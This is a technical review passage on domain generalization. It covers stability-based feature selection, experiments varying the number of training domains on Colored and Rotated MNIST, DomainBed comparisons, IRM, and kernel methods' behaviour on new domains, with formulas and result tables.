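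Choosing a combination of features requires more domains. A corollary in the paper covers every set of $q$ features out of $p$, provided that the number of domains $n$ satisfies $qp^q \le \frac{\delta}{2}e^{n/8}$. For sets of 25 features out of 2,000, that means 1,576 domains.

Symmetry is also a substantial assumption. Suppose a feature has an effect of 0.3 in four fifths of all domains and −0.3 in the rest, so its effects are not symmetric around their mean of 0.18. There is a 41% chance that none of four training domains has the reversed effect, in which case T will be enormous.

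### Results on digits and photographs

The theorem doesn't apply to the experiments, so we have to judge them by their results alone. Foster's group ran T-greedy on the same digit pairs that had shown the ordinary greedy method's weakness, training on eight pairs and testing on the ninth. T-greedy had a slightly lower AUROC than the ordinary method on the training pairs, but its scores on the training and held-out pairs started close together and separated more slowly as the model grew. This was true for different choices of held-out digit and on average over all of them.

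A smaller gap is useful in itself because it makes the in-domain score a better guide to the score on a new domain. When the model is small, someone who sees only the training pairs can reasonably estimate the AUROC on a new pair.

The second set of experiments was on similarity learning, where the classifier sees two images and decides whether they show the same kind of thing. A good similarity function could recognize that two pictures of dogs match even if its training data had no dogs. The model multiplies the two images' values for each feature and adds up the products with weights:

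$$y = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(X^1)\,\phi_i(X^2)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the $i$-th feature and $y$ is 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. A large weight $w_i$ means that agreement on that feature counts strongly towards a match.

For MNIST, each digit was a domain, with 1,000 matching pairs and 1,000 non-matching ones. The researchers trained on nine digits and tested on the tenth. T-greedy found up to 25 features that improved performance on the new digit, while the ordinary greedy method's training and test scores quickly diverged. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs vary in viewpoint, lighting and background, T-greedy found up to 50 useful features, while the ordinary greedy method did barely better than random guessing.

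These results favour T-greedy fairly clearly, and the photographs are a harder test than the digits. But the paper reports its results as curves, with few numbers, and compares T-greedy with only one alternative. It doesn't show whether a simpler change, such as a penalty on large weights, would have helped as much.

T-greedy also overfits. As it adds features, AUROC keeps rising on the training domains but eventually falls on the new one. Foster and colleagues suggest holding out another domain to decide when to stop, or stopping once the highest T-statistics are no higher than chance would produce. With eight domains and normally distributed effects, about one in 2,000 useless features will have a T above 5.4 by chance. With four domains, that threshold rises to 12.9. A stricter cut-off, which keeps the chance of any false selection below 5%, is 8.8 for eight domains and 35 for four, so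 the steady feature in the example would only just pass.

A stability test can detect only variation present in the training domains. If the even-odd classifier did rely on the absence of closed loops to recognize a 2, that feature would have had a fairly steady effect across 0s, 4s, 6s and 8s. T-greedy would probably have chosen it too, and then mistaken odd digits for 2s. In the eight-pair experiment, training included several digits without loops, so the feature's effect would have varied, giving it a lower T.

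### Words that work at every university

*Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses variation between domains differently. Its basic method keeps a feature only if the absolute correlation between that feature and the label is at least some threshold $\beta$ in every training domain, then trains an ordinary classifier on the remaining features.

The accompanying theorem assumes that a set of stable features determines the label perfectly and has the same distribution in every domain. Each stable feature must have a correlation clearly above $\beta$, and every other feature must fall clearly below it in more than a tenth of domains. Under these conditions, the number of domains needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, as in the theorem for T-statistics. An unstable feature that is weak in a tenth of domains passes the test in $n$ training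 domains with probability $0.9^n$, which is 66% for four domains. If there are 2,000 such features, removing them all with 95% confidence could take 101 domains.

The assumptions exclude one of the worst cases. A feature whose correlation is 0.5 in some domains and −0.5 in others passes the threshold everywhere, because the method ignores the sign. In their experiments, the researchers used a score that handles this better:

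$$s_k = |\hat\rho_k| - 2\,\mathrm{sd}(\hat\rho_k^1, \ldots, \hat\rho_k^n),$$

where $\hat\rho_k$ is the feature's overall correlation with the label and $\hat\rho_k^i$ is its correlation in domain $i$. A feature that changes sign has a large standard deviation, and so a low score.

They tested this score on web pages from computer science departments, where the task was to tell faculty pages from student pages. The training data was 711 pages from four universities, and the test data was 2,054 pages from 100 others. They selected features from 547 words, either by this score or by overall correlation alone, then trained decision trees, logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers on them. Selecting words by the score, which penalizes variation, generally led to lower error on the new universities. By the calculation above, 547 words would require 89 training domains rather than four,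 so this result also goes well beyond what the theorem guarantees.

One of the words most strongly associated with student pages was "19". The files included a header with the download time, and at some universities the student pages had been downloaded at around 19:00. The word would rank highly by overall correlation, but its correlation varied so much between universities that it received a large penalty. A person could have removed the headers by hand, but only after noticing the problem.

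The standard error in the T-statistic shrinks with more domains, while the standard deviation in Garg's score does not. If the erratic feature kept the same mean and spread over 100 domains, its T would rise from 1.5 to 7.5. We could then be confident that its average effect was positive, but if its effects were normally distributed, they would still be negative in about 23% of domains. A version of Garg's score that uses mean effects instead of correlations would stay near −0.67. T-statistics therefore suit Foster's group, which aims for a low average error over domains. Someone who wants a low error on nearly every domain has more reason to penalize the standard deviation.

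### Later uses of variation between domains

Researchers have since applied the same idea to neural networks, which learn their own features. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024) cites several of these methods, including risk extrapolation, which penalizes differences in error between training domains, and Fishr, which penalizes differences in the variance of the gradients used in each training step. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (2024) is closer to the work on feature effects because it looks for learned features whose correlation with the label is the same in every domain.

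Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that penalizing variation hasn't reliably beaten pooled training. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that pooled training still fails despite this result, and that a substantially better method may not have been found yet. Their analysis suggests that progress is difficult partly because classifiers come to depend on unstable features through several mechanisms, and a method that addresses one may leave the others in place.

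Research on feature selection has also continued separately. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) criticizes earlier stability-based methods for using rules of thumb to combine results and for not modelling the differences between domains. Its own method uses a single probabilistic model to represent both how well a set of features predicts and how stable it is across domains.

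*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) bounds a classifier's error on new domains, and the bound gets tighter as the classifier becomes more stable across domains. The bound also includes a term for the distance between the training domains and the new ones. Stability across four pairs of even digits would therefore guarantee little about odd digits, which are far from those pairs.

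## Experiments that vary the number of training domains

Few real datasets have enough domains to show how much each extra one helps, so researchers make artificial domains by altering MNIST digits. In Colored MNIST, images are labelled by whether the digit is 0–4 or 5–9, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong. Each label is paired with a colour, red or green, and the share of images whose colour matches their label differs between domains. A classifier that ignores colour can be at most 75% accurate, as *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) notes. A rule based on colour can beat that in some domains and do far worse in others. Rotated MNIST keeps the ordinary ten-digit task and rotates the images by a different angle in each domain.

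### Two training domains

The usual version of Colored MNIST has three domains, in which colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included it in DomainBed, their collection of seven datasets. They trained on pooled data from two domains, tested on the third, and repeated this for each choice of test domain.

| Colour agreement in training | Average | Colour agreement in the new domain | Accuracy there |
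|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 10% | 45% | 90% | 72.7% |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 80% | 73.2% |
| 90% and 80% | 85% | 10% | 10.0% |

The averages explain all three results. When shape and colour suggest different labels, the best classifier for the pooled training data follows whichever is right more often. Shape is right 75% of the time. In the last row, colour is right 85% of the time, so the classifier follows colour and is right for only 10% of images in the new domain. In the other two rows, colour barely predicts the label on average, so the classifier follows shape.

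Two training domains were therefore almost enough in the two cases where the relation between colour and label pointed in opposite directions in those domains, and useless in the third, where it pointed in the same direction. Newer methods haven't solved the third case. In *Moment Alignment* (2025), pooled training scored 10.1% on it, and three methods that make the domains more alike during training scored between 10.0% and 10.6%.

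### From 4 domains to 192

Wang, Wu and Zhang generated many more domains, up to 192 for training, in experiments that accompany their lower bound on the number needed. For Colored MNIST, they drew the rate at which colour agreed with the label at random between 0 and 100% for each training domain, and tested on a domain where it was 50%, which makes colour uninformative. For Rotated MNIST, they drew rotation angles between 0 and 90 degrees and tested at 45. They ran nine methods from DomainBed, including pooled training.

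They also compared three ways of choosing the final model: accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, a leave-one-domain-out test, and accuracy on labelled images from the test domain. The last is unavailable in practice. The table gives five-run averages for pooled training, with the final model chosen by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.

| Training domains | Colored MNIST | Rotated MNIST |
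|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 93.5% |
| 6 | 71.4% | 96.4% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 97.5% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 98.3% |
| 96 | 74.3% | 98.9% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 99.1% |

On Colored MNIST, going from 4 training domains to 10 raised accuracy by 5.3 points, while the next 182 domains added only 2.1, partly because accuracy was approaching its 75% ceiling. Accuracy was 8.0 points below the ceiling with 4 domains, 2.7 with 10 and 0.6 with 192, so the later domains still closed most of the remaining gap.

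The averaging argument also predicts an early gain. A classifier that fits the pooled data as well as possible uses colour only if average agreement is above 75% or below 25%. The probability of that is about 8% with four random domains of equal size and about 0.5% with ten. On Rotated MNIST, the chance that no training angle is within 10 degrees of the test angle falls from 37% with four domains to 8% with ten.

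Both test domains are also fairly easy. A classifier that relied entirely on colour would score 50% on this Colored MNIST test, but 10% on DomainBed's hard case. The 45-degree test is in the middle of the training range. In DomainBed's version of Rotated MNIST, which trains on five angles and tests on a sixth, pooled training was about 99% accurate at the angles in between but 95.6% at 0 degrees and 96.7% at 75, where it had to extrapolate.

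The researchers used DomainBed's default settings for every method because they wanted to see the trend rather than each method's best performance. With 192 domains, eight of the nine methods were within 0.4 points of one another on Colored MNIST. More domains helped the specialized methods but didn't give them a clear advantage over pooling.

### More domains or more images

Wang, Wu and Zhang gave every domain 7,000 images, so the training set grew from 28,000 images with 4 domains to 1.34 million with 192. MNIST has only 70,000 images, so the larger training sets must have reused digits in different colours.

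Another experiment varied the number of images per domain from 1,000 to 70,000. With four domains, increasing the images per domain from 7,000 to 70,000 raised the accuracy of pooled training from 67.0% to 73.7%, nearly as large a gain as using 192 domains produced. The results also allow a comparison in which the total number of images stays roughly constant.

| Training domains | Images per domain | Total images | Accuracy |
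|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40,000 | 160,000 | 73.2% |
| 10 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 73.7% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 73.1% |
| 48 | 4,000 | 192,000 | 74.4% |
| 96 | 2,000 | 192,000 | 73.3% |
| 192 | 1,000 | 192,000 | 66.5% |

Varying the number of training domains from 4 to 96 made almost no difference. Each setting was run only once, so one-point gaps may be noise, but the runs make it hard to attribute the main result to the number of domains. Four domains seem to have been varied enough to discourage the classifier from relying on colour, but it still had too few digit images to learn the digits' shapes. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which applies to the hardest possible distribution of domains.

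Another result suggests a flaw in the data. A larger network, VGG11, reached 78.1% with 96 domains and 80.0% with 192, above the 75% ceiling. The test set has several thousand images, so five extra points can't be due to chance. Most likely, digits from the test domain also appeared in training with the same wrong labels, and the network memorized them. If so, the smaller network's scores with many domains may also be slightly too high. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz avoided this problem in Rotated MNIST by giving each domain different digits.

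*Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) also describes earlier experiments in which adding training domains alone improved results on new ones. *Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025) varied the number of training domains from 5 to 100 on an artificial task, separating two crescent-shaped groups of points. Test error was under 10% with 20 domains and consistently under 5% with more than 50. In that task the classifier changes in a regular way from one domain to the next, which favours a method that can learn the pattern.

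### Adding domains without adding data

In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) increased the number of domains from 3 to 17 while keeping the total number of training images fixed. Their digits were coloured and rotated, and the test domain had upright digits with uninformative colour. One of the methods was CORAL, which penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's features.

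With a weak penalty, CORAL scored 50.8% with three or five domains, 72.0% with nine and 69.4% with 17. With the strongest penalty, it peaked at 67.7% with 11 domains and fell to 59.8% with 17. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decline to the penalty. Each new domain adds another requirement that features look the same across domains, which can force the network to discard information useful in only some of them. Their method aligns only the groups of domains that seem to share useful features, and its score fell less, from 75.3% to 73.5%.

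The penalty clearly matters, since performance declined more with stronger versions. But adding domains also added more rotations, while the test digits stayed upright, so a shortage of upright training digits may explain some of the decline. The experiment didn't include pooled training, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

*REVELIO* (2025) applied a similar control to real data, in a study of classifiers that estimate how demanding a task is for the person doing it. The new domains were a memory test, driving and two video games. The researchers cut the combined data from several source domains to the size of a single source. Diversity did not help in general. With driving as the new domain, AUROC fell to 0.41, below chance. On the other new domains, the average gain was 0.02 or 0.03, and only two of 12 comparisons were statistically significant. Adding data without adding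 diversity had no consistent effect either. Using several sources did protect against relying on one that transferred badly.

A possible reason for these mixed results is that extra domains help only if they differ from each other in the same way that the new domain differs from them. *Divergent Paths* (2026) separately varied the number of language models and the number of benchmarks in the training data for a classifier that predicts outcomes from records of AI agents at work. Training on records from two language models instead of one raised the mean AUROC on an unseen model from 0.795 to 0.835, close to the figure of about 0.86 for models included in training. The models had all worked on the same tasks, so the gain came from the variety of models. But AUROC on unseen benchmarks was no better than with an untrained encoder, however many benchmarks the training data included.

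### Methods designed for new domains

None of the eight specialized methods beat pooled training by more than a point on average across DomainBed's datasets. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models using held-out images from the training domains, pooled training averaged 67.0% accuracy and CORAL, the best alternative, averaged 67.2%. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times. They suspect that pooled training did better than in earlier papers because they used a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning.

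Invariant risk minimization (IRM), one of the eight, learns features for which the same linear classifier is best in every training domain. On Colored MNIST this should rule out colour, because the best weight for colour depends on how often it agrees with the label, which differs between the training domains.

Two domains may be too few for this requirement to work. Suppose one unstable feature has effects of 0.8 and 0.6 in the two domains, and another has effects of 0.5 and 0.7. Their sum has an effect of 1.3 in both. If the sum also has the same spread in both domains, a linear model trained with squared error would give it the same weight in each, so it would look stable. In a third domain the effects might be −0.2 and 0.1, and the sum's effect would drop to −0.1. With $n$ training domains, a combination looks stable only if its effect is equal in all of them. This imposes $n-1$ constraints,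 which usually take at least $n$ unstable features to satisfy.

Choosing the settings is a separate difficulty. On DomainBed's hard case, IRM scored 10.1% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings with held-out images from the training domains. It scored 65.2% when they used images from the test domain, compared with 30.0% for pooled training. So IRM could learn a rule based mostly on shape from just two domains, but selecting settings by accuracy on the training domains would not favour that rule, because following colour works better there. A leave-one-domain-out test has the same problem, since following colour is right at least 80% of the time in either domain.

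In experiments by Wang, Wu and Zhang, IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST rose from 55.0% with 4 training domains to 66.9% with 10 and 72.9% with 192. Pooled training was more accurate each time, though tuning might have changed that.

### Four ways to fail

In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) divide the error on new domains into four parts. They treat a network as a feature extractor followed by a linear classifier and measure four error rates.

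| Type of failure | Error rate to measure | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training set underfitting | The network's error on the training domains | It hasn't learned the task |
| Test set inseparability | The lowest error of any linear classifier on the new domains' features | The features lack information needed there |
| Training-test misalignment | The error on the new domains of one linear classifier fitted to all domains | No single boundary suits both old and new domains |
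| Classifier non-invariance | The network's actual error on the new domains | A suitable boundary exists, but training chose another |

Each part is the increase from one error rate to the next. For example, if the four rates were 2%, 5%, 9% and 30%, classifier non-invariance would account for 21 of the 30 points. Measuring the parts requires labels from the new domains, so the method diagnoses failures rather than predicting them.

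The researchers made their own version of Colored MNIST, with three digits that each had a different artificial colour in every domain. Most methods learned features that looked alike across the three training domains but not in the new one. Error there was usually above 80%, worse than the 67% expected from guessing. The features still separated the digits within the new domain, so the failures were misalignment and classifier non-invariance. Three training domains were enough for one method, which penalizes information about the domain in the features, to reach an error of 9%, but only at the right penalty strength.

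Inseparability accounted for the largest part of the better models' error on the Dutch tumour slides. Galstyan and colleagues therefore took a network pretrained on everyday photographs, froze its features, and trained only a linear classifier on the three training hospitals. Its error was 7.0% at the fifth hospital and 9.7% at the fourth, compared with 28.7% and 16.4% for a network trained from scratch. The pretrained network also had a different design, and the researchers had looked at results from the fifth hospital during their analysis. Even so, the improvement is very large given that they added no training hospitals. With the same frozen features, IRM had an error of 8.1% at the fifth hospital, slightly worse than the 7.7% for pooled training with a matching penalty on large weights.

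### Pretrained networks and the current comparison

Pretraining may supply the missing domains. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this by training CLIP on subsets of its usual kind of data that contained only natural images or only renditions, such as drawings and paintings. With only one of these domains in training, CLIP's performance on others fell to about the level of networks trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection of labelled photographs. CLIP's usual success on renditions therefore seems to depend on having seen many of them.

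Specialized methods now do better against pooled training than they did in 2020, though part of the improvement comes from newer networks. Nguyen and colleagues report that pooled training averaged 59.8% over four of DomainBed's datasets with ResNet-50, an older network, and 61.9% with a small pretrained transformer. Their method averaged 66.2% with the same transformer. The method adds several small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each contributes to a prediction.

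On PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, they also trained the network with experts by ordinary pooling. Accuracy was 86.2% for pooling without experts, 89.1% for pooling with them and 90.9% for the full method. Switching to the network with experts accounts for about three of the 4.7 points gained, and the treatment of domains accounts for the rest.

The method was also tested on wildlife photographs from 243 training cameras, with each camera's location treated as a domain. The average F-measure over species was 51.1% on new images from the same cameras and 33.2% on images from other cameras. Two related methods had gaps of 19 and 21 points. Some of the difference may come from a different mix of species at the new locations, but even with hundreds of training domains, performance at familiar locations was a poor guide to performance at new ones.

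## What kernel methods do on new domains

Kernels let a classifier's boundary bend, but Foster's group also found the digit failure in SVMs with various kernels. A kernel classifier's score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, $\sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x)$, plus a constant $b$. The weights are positive for positive examples and negative for negative ones. A Gaussian similarity falls to 0.011 at three kernel widths and 0.000004 at five, so far from all the training data the score is almost exactly $b$, and the sign of $b$ decides the label. In *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016) prove that the region an SVM labels positive is bounded if $b$ is negative and unbounded if $b$ is positive.

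### Scores far from the training data

Training sets $b$ to suit the known examples. Suppose these are so far apart, relative to the kernel's width, that their similarities to one another are practically zero. An SVM that allows no training errors then scores each positive example 1 and each negative example −1, so the weights are $1-b$ for positives and $-(1+b)$ for negatives. An SVM's weights must also sum to zero. With $p$ positives and $q$ negatives, this gives

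$$b = \frac{p-q}{p+q}.$$

In this extreme case, the sign of the constant depends only on which class had more training examples.

Suppose a classifier uses a kernel of width 1 and has three training examples, a 2 at $(2, 0)$ and other digits at $(-2, 0)$ and $(-2, -4)$. The constant is −1/3. A new digit at $(1, 10)$ that isn't a 2 is ten widths from the nearest example, so it scores −1/3 and gets the correct label, "not 2". If the training set instead has 2s at $(2, 0)$ and $(2, -4)$ and one other digit at $(-2, 0)$, the constant becomes +1/3, and the classifier labels the same new digit a 2.

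A negative constant can also cause errors. In the first training set, the 2 has a weight of 4/3, so the score is positive only within about 1.7 widths of it. If people in a new domain write their 2s differently enough that the images are three widths away, the classifier misses them all.

A linear score can instead grow without limit. A linear SVM trained on a 2 at $(2, 0)$ and another digit at $(-2, 0)$ has the score $x_1/2$. A new digit at $(1, 10)$ scores 0.5, and one ten times as far out, at $(10, 100)$, scores 5. If the score is treated as the log-odds that the digit is a 2, a score of 5 means a probability of 99.3%, even though no training example is nearby.

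Networks with ReLU units, which compute functions made of linear pieces, have the same problem. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) describes a known result that multiplying an input by a large enough number can push such a network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that this happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network. Confidence can approach 100% in this way only if inputs can grow without limit, and the pixel values of an image can't. The 2018 paper also proves that networks built from Gaussian kernels give all classes nearly equal probability far from the data. That theorem assumes the class scores have no constant term; with constant terms, the probabilities would approach values set by those constants.

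The width of a Gaussian kernel determines which inputs count as far away. With a width of 10, an SVM trained on the same two points as the linear one gives the digit at $(1, 10)$ a score of 0.31, so it too classifies the digit as "2". People often choose the width by cross-validation on the training data, but this doesn't show which width would suit a new kind of input.

Neither kind of score is reliable far from the data, because the correct label depends on what the new input is. But the Gaussian score has one practical advantage. When all the similarities are close to zero, the input is unfamiliar, and the classifier could decline to answer.

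### Predicting the error when the inputs change

New inputs often differ only moderately from the old ones, and the error then depends on how the two distributions overlap. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derive a formula for the expected squared error on test inputs, averaged over possible training sets. Kernel regression fits numerical labels, such as −1 and 1 for two classes, by minimizing squared error plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on complicated functions. The $m$ training examples come from a distribution $p(x)$ and the test inputs from another, $\tilde p(x)$, but the correct answer for each input is the same in both, which makes this covariate shift.

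The target function, which gives the correct answers, can be split into a sum of patterns. A kernel method learns some patterns almost completely and others hardly at all, depending on the kernel and the training inputs. Its error on new data depends on how large the unlearned parts of the patterns are on that data.

The patterns are the kernel's eigenfunctions $\phi_j$ under the training distribution, which satisfy

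$$\int p(x')\,k(x,x')\,\phi_j(x')\,dx' = \eta_j\,\phi_j(x).$$

A pattern with a large eigenvalue $\eta_j$ takes few examples to learn. If the target contains pattern $j$ with coefficient $a_j$, training leaves on average a remainder of

$$r_j = \frac{\kappa}{m\eta_j+\kappa}\,a_j.$$

Here $\kappa$ is an effective penalty, which solves $\kappa = \lambda + \kappa\sum_j \eta_j/(m\eta_j+\kappa)$. The test distribution enters through the overlap matrix,

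$$O_{jl} = \int \tilde p(x)\,\phi_j(x)\,\phi_l(x)\,dx,$$

which is the identity matrix if the two distributions are the same. With label noise of variance $\nu^2$, the expected error is

$$E = \sum_{j,l} r_j\,O_{jl}\,r_l \;+\; \frac{\gamma'}{1-\gamma}\Big(\nu^2+\sum_j r_j^2\Big),$$

where

$$\gamma=\sum_j \frac{m\eta_j^2}{(m\eta_j+\kappa)^2}, \qquad \gamma'=\sum_j O_{jj}\,\frac{m\eta_j^2}{(m\eta_j+\kappa)^2}.$$

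The first sum is the systematic error from unlearned patterns. The rest comes from chance differences between training sets, including noise in their labels.

Suppose there are two patterns, with remainders of 0.1 and 0.5. If the distributions match, the systematic error is $0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26$. If the second pattern's mean square doubles in the new data, so that $O_{22} = 2$, the error rises to 0.51. If the mean square halves instead, the error falls to 0.135. A change of distribution can lower the error when the new data contains less of what the classifier failed to learn.

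Canatar and colleagues demonstrated this on 1,000 MNIST images of 8s and 9s, using the neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of an extremely wide neural network. They drew training examples evenly from all 1,000 images, then used the formula to search for weightings of the same images in the test that would minimize or maximize the error. Some weightings gave lower error than the even one, and others gave higher error. The predictions closely matched experiments with kernel regression and with real networks of 2,000 units per layer.

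The error was lower because the test was easier. As the search ran longer, it put more and more of the weight on a single image. We have no reason to expect a new hospital to supply mostly easy cases, so the result doesn't make a change of domain less risky.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the test distribution even and searched for the best way to draw 30 training examples. The best weighting favoured typical 8s and 9s, close to the centre of their class, and gave lower error than even sampling. But a weighting chosen for a small training set could be worse than even sampling for a larger one. The search also used the exact test distribution, which someone preparing for an unknown domain wouldn't have.

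### Directions that never vary in training

The theory is most relevant to a shortage of domains when some property of the inputs is constant in training but varies later. Three hospitals might all use the same scanner setting, for example. Canatar and colleagues analyse this for linear regression with a linear target. Suppose $M$ directions vary in the training inputs, and all directions vary in the test inputs, with variance $\tilde\sigma^2$. Let $A$ be the share of the target's squared weights that lies in the $M$ directions, and $B$ the share in the others. With no label noise, a negligible penalty and at most $M$ training examples, their formula simplifies to

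$$E = \tilde\sigma^2\Big[\Big(1-\frac{m}{M}\Big)A + B\Big].$$

The first term reaches zero once there are as many examples as varying directions, but $B$ remains however many examples there are. If $B$ is 20%, the error is always at least a fifth of the error from always predicting zero. The factor $\tilde\sigma^2$ means that doubling the spread of the test inputs quadruples the error, because a mistake in a linear score grows with distance.

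When examples are scarce, making them more varied can increase the error. In one of the paper's simulations, the target depends on 60 directions, but 40 of them carry about 99.5% of the squared weight. By the formula, the error with 30 examples is about 25% of the target's variance if they vary only in those 40 directions, and 50% if they vary in all 60. With 60 examples, the error is zero if they vary in all 60 directions and 0.5% if they vary only in the 40. So someone with little data may do better to leave out minor variation, but only if they know which variation is minor.

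The theory assumes that the labelling rule stays the same in the new domain, so it doesn't cover cases like Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses. It predicts squared error rather than the share of wrong labels. Its derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which isn't fully rigorous, though the simulations support the result. It also treats the training data as draws from a single distribution and the new domain as given, so we can't use it to work out how many training domains are enough. The MNIST tests only reweighted familiar images and included no new kind of digit.

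### A classifier that changes with the domain

Blanchard and colleagues instead use kernels to let the classifier depend on the domain. One of their applications is sorting blood cells by type from physical and chemical measurements. These measurements vary from patient to patient, so no fixed boundary between cell types works for every patient. Yet an expert can draw a suitable boundary for a new patient just by looking at plots of the unlabelled cells, so the unlabelled data must contain information about where the boundary belongs.

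Their kernel compares pairs, each made up of an input $x$ and the distribution of inputs $P$ in its domain. It is a product of two similarities:

$$\bar k\big((P,x),(P',x')\big) = k_P(P,P')\;k_X(x,x').$$

The method compares two domains by calculating a squared distance $D^2$ between them. This is the average similarity between inputs within the first domain, plus the same average for the second, minus twice the average similarity across the two. The domain similarity is $k_P = e^{-D^2/2\sigma_P^2}$, where $\sigma_P$ is another width. The method uses this kernel in an SVM that is ordinary except that it has no constant $b$.

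Training examples therefore count for more when their domain is similar to the input's. Suppose an input resembles a positive example from hospital A and a negative example from hospital B, with a similarity of 0.8 to each and weights of 1 and −1. If the input comes from a new hospital with a similarity of 0.9 to A and 0.3 to B, its score is $0.8\times(0.9-0.3) = 0.48$, so the label is positive. If the two hospital similarities were swapped, the same input would score −0.48. A pooled SVM corresponds to setting $k_P$ to 1 for every pair of domains, so it would give the input a score of 0 in both cases.

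This works best if the distribution of inputs determines the labelling rule. The researchers built an artificial task with that property. The points in each domain fill an ellipse rotated to a random angle, and the label depends on which side of the long axis a point is on. The unlabelled points show the ellipse's angle, which gives the boundary. A pooled SVM had an error of about 50%, no better than guessing, whatever the amount of data. The table gives the errors of the new method.

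| Examples per domain | 16 training domains | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36.0% | 33.1% | 31.7% |
| 32 | 30.4% | 29.3% | 23.9% |
| 256 | 23.8% | 7.2% | 1.3% |

More domains helped greatly when each had 256 examples, but little when each had eight, probably because eight examples don't show the angle of an ellipse very well. Adding examples also helped much less when there were few domains. Going from 32 to 256 examples per domain cut the error by 6.6 points with 16 domains and by 22.6 points with 256 domains.

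The theory in the paper has the same two ingredients. For $n$ training domains with $m$ examples each, the difference between the average training loss and the expected loss on new domains is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(n/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The bound assumes Gaussian kernels, a limit on the classifier's complexity and a large unlabelled sample from the new domain. Unlimited examples per domain remove only its first term. The other terms halve when the number of domains quadruples. The bound's constants are unspecified, so it doesn't determine whether four domains are enough for a particular task.

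The improvement over pooling was much smaller on real blood cells. With 20 training patients and 16,384 cells from each, the method's error was 8.6%, compared with 9.3% for a pooled SVM. With five patients, the errors were 9.1% and 9.4%. Using only 1,024 cells per patient barely changed the method's error in either case.

One regression task was to predict a symptom score for people with Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. With 100 recordings per person, the method's root-mean-square error fell from 12.7 with ten training patients to 7.5 with 35. With 20 recordings per person, it fell only from 13.8 to 11.2.

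*A Generalization Error Bound for Multi-class Domain Generalization* (Deshmukh, Lei and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to more than two classes and compared it with a pooled SVM on four tasks.

| Task | Training domains | Pooled error | Error with domain similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated artificial squares, ten classes | 80 | 70.7% | 25.4% |
| Matching radio signals to satellites | 400 launches | 12.0% | 8.3% |
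| Rotated MNIST | 80 | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| Recognizing activities from a phone's sensors | 20 people | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The gain on Rotated MNIST is about as large as the reported spread of the results, so it may be partly chance. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that the method made no difference to activity recognition because the people were already very similar. The largest gains, here and in the earlier paper, were on artificial tasks designed so that the inputs reveal the labelling rule. The blood-cell comparison had the fewest training domains, with five.

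The method needs a sample of unlabelled inputs from the new domain before it can make good predictions there. A hospital couldn't use it on its first slide, but could after collecting a batch. The hospital wouldn't need to retrain the classifier, because the new inputs only change the domain similarities in the score. The comparison with pooling is slightly uneven, because the pooled SVM gets no information about the new domain.

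### Flexible kernels and few domains

A Gaussian kernel is universal, meaning that its weighted sums can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes. It can therefore fix errors caused by a flat boundary that doesn't fit the training domains. With enough examples, it can learn a very complicated boundary between 2s and other even digits.

That flexibility also means that the training data don't determine the labels of unseen inputs. The matrix of Gaussian similarities among any set of distinct points is invertible, so some weighted sum of those similarities takes any chosen values at the points. For any training set without contradictory labels and any new input, the kernel's space therefore contains one function that fits all the training labels and labels the new input a 2, and another that fits them equally well and labels it "not 2". Training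 favors smoother functions, which may or may not suit the new domain.

The same difficulty arises when comparing domains. Three training hospitals give the classifier only three input distributions to learn from, however many slides each hospital supplies. If a new hospital is three, four and five widths $\sigma_P$ from the training hospitals, examples from the nearest one count 33 times as much as those from the next nearest. The method therefore relies almost entirely on one hospital that isn't much like the new one. The input similarity $k_X$ also causes trouble, because an unusual digit can be unlike every training image, whatever the domain similarities are.

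A kernel can extrapolate if it correctly encodes how the pattern continues. Canatar and colleagues fitted a repeating wave using a kernel made of waves that repeat over the same interval. When the training inputs covered only a narrow range, the method still recovered the curve outside that range, though it needed more than 100 examples per feature instead of about one. A fit with a Gaussian kernel would eventually flatten out beyond the same range. For a tumour classifier, the equivalent would be a kernel that ignores changes in stain colour, if pathologists know that those changes don't affect the diagnosis.

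## Linear and kernel classifiers moved between datasets

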